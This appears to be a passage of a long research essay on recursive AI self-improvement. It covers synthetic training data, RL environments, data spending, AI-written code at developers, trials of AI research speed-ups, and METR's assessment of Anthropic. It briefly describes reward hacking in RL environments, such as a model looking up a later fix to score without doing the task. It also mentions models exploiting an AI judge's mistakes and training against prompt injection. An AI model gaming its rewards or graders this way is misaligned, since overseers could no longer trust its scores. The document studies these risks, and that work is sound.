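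Patel and Han could tune only a few settings, so their error bars also leave out part of the uncertainty about recipes. Tuning can matter as much as the choice of corpus. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's version with the same data and budget, a gap almost as large as the smaller of Nemotron-CC's advantages over its two rivals.

Finally, compute multipliers leave out much of what model research achieved. Patel and Han point out that many innovations made larger training runs possible by preventing unstable training or reducing memory use. A multiplier measured in small runs captures little or none of this benefit. The study also covers only pretraining, while much of the progress since 2024 came from RL. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem before answering, brought gains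 equivalent to about 10x more compute on some maths and science tests.

### Could AI researchers speed up data progress?

Even if a large share of AI gains came from data, this would limit self-improvement less if AI could improve the data. Ryan Greenblatt suggests that automated researchers could find better corpora by testing different selections of text. If so, data progress might accelerate once AI does the research, even if people were responsible for all of it until now.

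Such tests are cheap. Allen-Zhu estimates that one run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. At the same price per operation, one of Patel and Han's largest runs would cost about $20, so $100,000 would pay for nearly 5,000 of them.

Small tests also predict larger ones fairly well. For *DataDecide* (2025), the research institute Ai2 trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on different corpora and scored them on ten tasks. When it compared the corpora in pairs, the one that worked better at 150 million parameters also worked better at 1 billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for narrowing down options, but about one choice in five would still be wrong, and 1 billion parameters is far below frontier scale. Since the best filter changes with compute, AI researchers would need some larger runs to confirm their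 choices.

Faster testing also doesn't create new human text, so it would only use up the gains from better selection sooner, as in the growth spurts described earlier. For Greenblatt's point to support lasting acceleration, AI would also have to use the same trial and error to improve the data it generates, such as rewritten text, new problems and RL environments. Ho and Whitfill consider this conceivable.

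### Experiments that could settle the question

Patel and Han suggest repeating their experiment at larger scales to see whether the gains from data or from recipes grow faster with compute. At Allen-Zhu's price, training 8-billion-parameter models with the oldest and newest recipes, each on the oldest and newest corpora, would take four runs and cost about $400,000. All 49 combinations would cost about $5 million. The oldest corpora are too small for runs of this size, so the researchers would also have to separate the effect of better text from that of more text.

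They also propose taking a small, high-quality corpus and comparing the effect of expanding it with synthetic data against that of repeating it. The tests of rewritten text in the previous section did this for particular methods. A more informative test for recursive self-improvement would have several successive generations of models write the new text, with the same human source and compute budget each time. If text from better models kept producing larger gains, AI-generated data could replace curation. If the gains levelled off, the slowdown in the table above would be more likely.

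Patel and Han also want to know how much new high-quality data improves a model's abilities, in both pretraining and post-training. Ho lists the rate of progress in post-training as a major unknown, because there is too little public information on how much compute developers spend on post-training.

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much progress depends on chips by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve their models. If researchers with small budgets found improvements that also worked in large runs, a fixed supply of hardware would be less of an obstacle to progress. But confirming that an improvement works at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

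## What developers disclose about their training data

Controlled experiments show what AI-generated data can do, mostly for small models. Only the developers know how much of it goes into the large models people use. Some companies that release their models' weights (the trained parameters) disclose part of this information in technical reports, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose very little.

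### AI-written text in pretraining

The clearest figures are for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee AI. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI prepared a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. If all the synthetic text entered the mixture once, AI wrote about 40% of the pretraining text.

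This text started as human work. DatologyAI picked good web pages and code files, then used AI to turn them into questions and answers, rewrite them in a more instructive style, or pack their information more densely.

Nvidia's figures are harder to interpret because they combine web pages with AI-generated text. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company pretrained its 550-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of varied data and then 5 trillion of higher-quality data. Filtered web pages and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, or roughly 46% overall. The report's text doesn't give a figure for each, and other parts of the corpus also contain AI-written material, so the AI-written share could be above or below 46%. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also gives a single total, 2.5 trillion new English tokens, for recent web pages, rephrased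 text and translations into English.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | About 40%, if all the synthetic text entered the mixture once |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | Unclear; filtered and synthetic web text together make up about 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | No figure |

Small models, at least, can be trained entirely on synthetic data. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a family of models trained this way, the smallest with 56 million parameters.

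OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many tokens they train their leading models on or what share of those tokens is AI-generated. They also don't disclose how many RL environments they use for these models, how many of those environments were built by AI, or how much computing power they use to generate data. Open-weight developers withhold some of this information too. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* notes that the companies whose reports put synthetic data at the core of agentic RL release neither the datasets nor a detailed account of how they made them.

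### Why the share of tokens can mislead

Most of the information in rewritten text still comes from people, so even an exact figure of 40% would not mean that AI-written text produced 40% of a model's ability. In a small example from *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Claude was asked for short stories about a historic event, without a source document, and set three out of four at the Lighthouse of Alexandria. With a Wikipedia article in the prompt, a model has specific facts to work from and its output is more varied.

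Sirovatka and colleagues credit Trinity Large's benchmark results to DatologyAI's data preparation as a whole, which also included selecting the best human documents. The controlled tests of rewritten text described earlier suggest that AI-written text helped, but they can't show how much it helped this model.

Developers can also generate far more text with AI than they use. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia generated about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English web pages. It then gave Nemotron 3.5 Super an extra training stage of 100 billion tokens. Only 10 billion of these were in Indian languages, less than 0.4% of the number Nvidia had generated, and some of those came from natural text. Scores on five Indian-language tests still rose by 5 to 10 points, but Nvidia didn't measure how much of this gain came from the synthetic text.

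Small synthetic datasets can have large measured effects. In one test in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia continued a model's pretraining for 100 billion tokens, with AI-written questions and answers in the mixture. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average maths score barely moved. Nvidia had based the new questions on the training sections of public benchmarks and kept their format and difficulty. It excluded the test questions, but some of the gain may still reflect familiarity with the type of test.

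In a second test, adding legal material raised the average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. The added datasets, which Nvidia calls synthetic, include official regulations and judicial ethics opinions that people wrote, so this gain can't be attributed to AI-generated data alone either.

### Other models as teachers

Distillation makes the AI-generated share of tokens even less informative. Nvidia distilled its small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model from a larger one over 1 trillion tokens of existing training text. The training objective gave a weight of 0.9 to matching the larger model's predictions and 0.1 to predicting the actual next token. Any of that text written by people would count as human data, even though most of the weight was on imitating an AI.

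In this case the teacher was a bigger model, but the largest model in a family needs other kinds of teachers. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models, each for one field, and then trained Ultra to match them on Ultra's own attempts at tasks. DeepSeek merges its specialists in a similar way, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this step entirely replaced the RL stage in which the previous version learned several kinds of task together. The improvement still begins with RL, because that is how the specialists learn.

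Developers also use other companies' models as teachers. Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3 models to write factual and legal questions, and Google's Gemma 4 to translate text into Indian languages, grade the translations and rewrite the poor ones. Nvidia acknowledges that a model may favour its own translations when grading them. Using a competitor's model to generate training data can help a developer catch up, but that is weak evidence that AI-generated data can produce models better than the best existing ones.

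### How developers get RL environments

Tasks are the scarce material in post-training, because the model produces its own attempts. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers how they make or use tasks. A copy of a holiday-rental website, for example, can support hundreds of tasks, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. A coding environment often has only one task.

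Coding tasks are the easiest to produce automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the process behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks. It starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 software projects and keeps those that solved a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model then writes installation instructions for each project, and the system checks the human fix against the tests, much as in the GLM-5 pipeline. This leaves 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used a similar number of coding tasks from GitHub, 24,667, to train DeepSeek-V3.2.

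AI can get more tasks out of the same software. In a system called SWE-smith, a language model adds bugs to working code, and the system keeps each bug that makes at least one existing test fail. But the supply of good software still matters. Kourabi and Patel believe demand is high enough for buyers to acquire defunct start-ups just for their private code.

Creating training tasks for office work requires more human labour. Software engineers build a copy of the application, and specialists such as accountants, doctors or lawyers then design tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score them. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most scoring rubrics in January 2026, although a few companies were trying to have models write them.

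The builders then have to set the right difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, but developers can keep using the software around them. For instance, they buy copied websites once and reuse them for later models.

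Builders also have to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a coding environment, the model might look up a later version of the project that contains the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check for this.

A typical task costs $200 to $2,000, and a few cost as much as $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. The environment company Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power per task during RL, so a faulty task can waste more money on computing than the developer saved by buying a cheaper task.

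### Where people are still needed

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that human expertise severely limits the work. The company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing the tasks takes people who are very good at such attacks, and he said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". McIntyre warned that trying to expand too quickly would "just produce slop".

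A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain disagreed with McIntyre, saying that "finding the experts isn't that hard" but managing them and checking their work is. They could both be right, since competent accountants are far easier to find than top attackers. If so, difficulty finding experts should become more common as models catch up with ordinary professionals and only the best people can still set useful tasks. Both sources sell environments, so they have a commercial reason to stress how hard the work is.

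Some of the data that developers buy as human expertise may be AI-generated. A researcher at a smaller AI company asked how a manager can be sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". There is no published figure for how much of the data is produced this way.

### Environments built without experts

Several projects in 2025 and 2026 used AI for most of this work. In the most relevant result, from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model wrote general agent tasks. DeepSeek sampled 50 of them and found that they were difficult both for that model and for the leading closed models of the time. Training with RL on these synthetic tasks alone substantially improved performance on agent benchmarks, while training with RL only in coding and search environments did not. So a model can write useful training tasks that it can't reliably solve itself.

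*QUEST* (2026) used an automated process to write 8,000 web research tasks and their scoring rubrics without human annotation. Models with 2 to 35 billion parameters trained on these tasks came close to or beat leading closed systems across eight benchmarks.

In *MintAct* (2026), coding agents build mock phone and desktop applications and write tasks for them in a fully automated loop. The applications need no emulator or virtual machine, so the developers can run thousands of them on their own training cluster. A language model judges whether each task is complete and supplies the reward. The same judge scores the held-out tasks, so a model that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score higher on them without getting better at the tasks.

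*EnvFactory* (2026) used Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to propose, build and check environments for tool use, and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to generate examples of tools in use. The training ran on eight GPUs, which suggests that the model being trained was much smaller than the ones that made its data. If so, this was closer to distillation than to a frontier model training on its own data.

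AI can also improve the way it makes tasks. *Autodata* (2026) compares a simple method of writing questions with an agent that works more like a data scientist. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 examples from the simple method raised its score on a harder set of test questions from 0.366 to 0.500, while training it on 1,300 of the agent's examples raised it to 0.632. The harder questions came from the agent's method, which could have favoured it, but training on the agent's examples also gave a higher score on the simple method's questions (0.774 against 0.727).

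| Project | Amount | What people supplied | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Over 10,000 coding environments | Software, bug reports and fixes | Wrote code to read the test results |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 coding tasks | Software, fixes and tests | Wrote installation instructions |
| *QUEST* | 8,000 research tasks | No annotation | Wrote tasks and rubrics |
| *MintAct* | Thousands of environments | No manual step in the loop | Built environments, wrote tasks and judged results |

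The fully automated projects cover web research and the use of ordinary software, which today's models already know well. More specialised work still seems to need experts at the start. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering, describes how experts review real semiconductor work scenarios and AI then builds environments from them, so a few experts can provide the basis for many tasks. The developers also used the process to generate training data for game development, with good results.

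AI-made environments have technical problems too. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that when a language model simulates the environment itself, it often invents facts or contradicts what happened earlier. Hand-built software is more reliable but costly and slow to produce. Projects like MintAct try to avoid both problems by having AI write real software. This software behaves consistently once it works, but it can still be wrong. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many website copies are buggy and useless because people had AI write them without enough care.

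Developers would need fewer environments if skills carried over from one field to another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that large-scale RL on coding agents also improved other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. DeepSeek, however, found that training on coding and search alone didn't help on its agent benchmarks. The results may differ because of the tests or the amount of training. How well skills carry over matters a lot for how many experts developers will need.

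### Spending on data

Developers' spending is an indirect measure of how much they depend on outside data. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market That Makes LLMs* estimates that companies will spend about $9.3 billion on external data for AI in 2026. The figure covers data services for testing and deployment as well as training, and includes spending by companies other than the leading developers.

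*The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments alone in the following year. By comparison, Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI. The venture capitalist Brian Zhan said in a 2026 conference talk that leading developers were budgeting billions of dollars for environments. Zhan also argues in *The RL Environment Land Grab* that models can exploit any environment people make, and that results from physical experiments are a more lasting source of feedback.

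These amounts are still small compared with spending on chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* concludes that human data probably costs more than compute, but it counts only the running cost of final training runs, not data centres or earlier research. Human data could easily cost more than the final runs and still be a small part of total spending.

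None of these figures include the cost of generating data in-house. Transformer reports that "some guesses" put it at around 20% of compute. The likely source is the *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025. It uses that figure for OpenAI in 2024 and for a leading AI company in 2025 and 2026, but labels the section "a best guess not an informed forecast". In its example, OpenAI's GPT-4o generates 500 trillion tokens, and grading and filtering leave about 30 trillion for training. If OpenAI spent 20% of its compute on generating data in 2026, this would cost it about $10 billion, slightly more than Slator's estimate for the whole external market.

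The evidence is better on how much compute goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared estimated training costs with total research spending on compute at three companies. Final runs for released models took 12.3% of that spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, and roughly 10% at OpenAI, as mentioned earlier. The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents. The estimates of training costs are rough, especially for MiniMax, where they depend heavily on one video model.

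These results don't confirm the 20% guess. The remaining 77% to 90% includes synthetic data, experiments and models the companies never released, and Denain and Wu can't separate them. The split in AI 2027 also looks quite different from theirs. It implies that, excluding compute used to serve and monitor customers, OpenAI spent about 62% of its 2024 compute on training runs, 31% on synthetic data and only 6% on experiments. Both splits can be true only if most of that training went into models OpenAI didn't release.

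The missing breakdown matters for forecasts of self-improvement. Generating data more efficiently would free many chips for experiments if data generation takes up most of the remaining compute, but it would do little to relieve the chip shortage if experiments take up most of it.

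## Trials and records of AI doing AI research

Leading developers publish more about how much of their research AI does than about how much of their training data it writes. Most of the research figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent work. There is less evidence on whether this activity improves the next model, and the results are more mixed.

### How much of the code AI writes

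Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In a later securities filing, Anthropic said Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September. At Google, AI generates 50% of new code, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

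The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. People also choose to write different things when code is easier to produce. In April 2026, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic presents it as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it didn't save the company four years of work.

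Anthropic's research has not sped up in proportion to the share of its code that AI writes. The company's August 2026 Risk Report credits Claude with a "large majority" of its merged code, but the company did not yet believe that AI was making its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### The 26% estimate

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to measure all of its AI research and development. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*.

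Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI they use. A separate Claude model rated the findings on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but over 90% involved at least collaboration.

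The sharp rise since February partly reflects where the threshold for "AI-led" sits on the scale. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all above it within a few months, so Claude's contribution to the research may have grown less than 26-fold.

The ratings also come from Claude models judging Claude's own work. They rely on written records, which probably give a fuller account of what an agent did than of what a researcher thought about beforehand. A quarter of the work doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress, since Claude could lead every routine repair of a crashed training run while people make the few decisions that determine how good the next model is.

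### OpenAI's usage records

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents did less work than humans in total. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000.

An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, because some agent time goes into failed attempts and the successful ones often need human help. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention.

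The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

The records are more informative about the kinds of work the agents do. In January they mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they also did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of runs, and one team had stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed technical help. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as these measures have.

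OpenAI's classification puts code and datasets into a single "build" phase, so we can't tell from the records how much agent work goes into making training data. That work is part of both the research route and the data route.

### Randomised trials with software developers

In principle, researchers can use a randomised trial to estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it, which they can't learn from usage records. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their effects on research, ran such a trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

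That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Trial and participants | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
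| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made it harder to persuade them. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that "AI can finish … in just 2 hours" but that would take 20 hours by hand.

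Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. For example, suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

The developers' working habits also made the effect of AI harder to measure. Some ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard to say how long either had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably.

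METR is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks or running shorter, better-paid experiments. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join. Asking people how much time they save avoids the recruitment problem, but METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

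These trials also cover only software tasks, which are one part of AI research.

### Faster training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, provides more direct evidence, because some of its code was used in training the company's Gemini models. A language model proposes changes to a program, the system runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, hardware design and matrix-multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's uses.

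Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel alone could have saved more than that.

A 1% saving in training time is worth a lot of money in a large training run, but it is a small step in software progress. Halving the training time takes about 69 such savings, compounded. An AI system relying only on savings of this size would have to find a new one every two or three days to double software efficiency every six months.

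Gains can be much larger on code that nobody has optimised. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

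The test shows how much better models have become at this kind of work, but a developer can't expect a 52-fold gain on its main training code, because engineers have already spent years improving it. Moonshot's use of an early Kimi K3 for kernel work is closer to the real task.

People still have to set up an automated search for better code. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Starting from a simple script, the system generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers had to build the test environment, do a small trial run, and work out why designs that scored well during the search did less well on data held back from it. They then had to remove computing bottlenecks in the larger run. Probes help developers monitor a model and don't make it more capable, but a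 search for better training methods would need the same kind of preparation.

### New training methods and the NanoGPT speedrun

Making existing code faster is easier to test than finding a better learning algorithm. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, involves both. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible, and each record builds on earlier ones. Participants can change the network's architecture, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the code that runs on the chips.

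*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce these human discoveries one at a time. Agents built on models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini struggled to match the human speed-ups, even when given a detailed explanation of the code changes behind the next record.

Those models are now far behind the frontier. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Today's agents may well do much better on the speedrun too.

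A high score on the old records would be hard to interpret because the winning code is public, and a newer model may have seen it during training. A new record would be better evidence, since there would be no published solution to copy, but it wouldn't show whether the method helps in large training runs. Some tricks that save time in a run of a few minutes bring no benefit at larger scale, while the benefit of other improvements, such as Canon layers, barely shows up in small runs.

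### An automated research project

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test in which AI agents ran a whole research project, from forming hypotheses to interpreting the results. The agents studied how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They ran experiments in parallel and shared their findings with one another.

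Anthropic measured progress as the share of a performance gap that a method closed. The gap ran from the weak supervisor's score to the strong model's score after training on correct answers. For example, if the supervisor scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80, a method that produced a score of 70 would close half the gap.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. They worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, so the result doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher hour for hour. But the agents' computing power cost about $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour, which is far less than a leading AI company pays its researchers.

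People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which limits how much it could improve the next Claude.

In this project, as in AlphaEvolve and the training-code test, the agents could try something, get a score within a reasonable time and try again. Mathematics and coding suit RL for the same reason. The research route and the data route therefore share a weakness, since both work best where there is a reliable way to check the result.

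### Choosing what to do next

Most research decisions don't come with a score. To test judgement on such decisions, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude. At each of these moments, the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 beat it 64% of the time.

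Anthropic points out that the test includes only moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. The result therefore doesn't mean that the newer model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. With 129 cases, chance alone could also move either percentage by about 8 points up or down. The improvement between models is more meaningful than the comparison with people, provided the judge doesn't simply prefer newer models' suggestions.

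Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This skill could help developers avoid many wasted experiments, but someone still has to come up with ideas worth comparing.

Results were less encouraging when the research organisation Epoch AI tried six recent models on real tasks from its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a researcher's job.

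Models might also rate their own output above better work by people. That would be a serious problem for a developer that used them to choose which research results to build on, or to grade research as training data for their successors. The grader would reward the kind of work it could already produce, much as a majority vote reinforces a model's most common mistake.

Epoch studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks differ from those at OpenAI or Anthropic. A model can also save a researcher time without meeting the standard of an employee, if correcting its work takes less time than doing the task without it.

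### Why faster coding brings smaller gains in research

Suppose that a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 4 hours and the project takes 64, so research becomes 1.56 times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 hours. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

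Here p is the share of time that coding originally took and s is how many times faster it has become.

| Coding's share of research time | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11x | 1.22x | 1.25x |
| 40% | 1.25x | 1.56x | 1.67x |
| 60% | 1.43x | 2.17x | 2.50x |
| 80% | 1.67x | 3.57x | 5.00x |

These shares are illustrative, but the pattern explains how Claude could write most of Anthropic's code without doubling the speed of the company's research. It also shows why better coding alone can't drive self-improvement for long. In the 100-hour project, a second tenfold increase in coding speed would cut the coding from 4 hours to 24 minutes but speed up the research by only another 6%.

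Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. If people need 10 extra hours to review the AI's code, the project takes 74 hours instead of 64, and the speed-up falls from 1.56x to 1.35x. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the amount of code Claude produces. It now also has Claude review every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

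The formula can also understate the gain, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects in the same way. When code takes less effort to write, they can choose projects that need more of it or run several at once. Agents are also taking on other parts of the work, such as the troubleshooting and monitoring in OpenAI's records.

Anthropic argues that the need for human judgement may not slow progress much. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, a researcher could get through 20 times as many projects.

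But each project also needs experiments, which require chips. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and substitutes only moderately well for compute, as in one case discussed earlier, a 1.56-fold gain in labour raises total research effort by about 16%. The 20-fold gain would raise it to about 2.7 times its original level. Both figures would be higher if researchers could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

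## An outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI's research work speeds up development of the next model comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff were at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered some unreleased models, which METR studied from records and did not ask to test.

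METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### How much faster the models are improving

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team was not unanimous.

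The main public evidence of acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x plausible |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
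| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index like AECI also depends on assumptions about how much harder one task is than another. If these overstate the difficulty of the newest tasks, recent models will seem to have improved more than they have. Different assumptions about difficulty produce the range from 1.1x, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

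METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their AECI scores suggested, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Two further problems affect all of these estimates. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster, and its newest models score close to the maximum on more and more benchmarks.

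The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The company meets it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

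The private version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a central estimate of just under twofold acceleration, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

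### What Anthropic redacted

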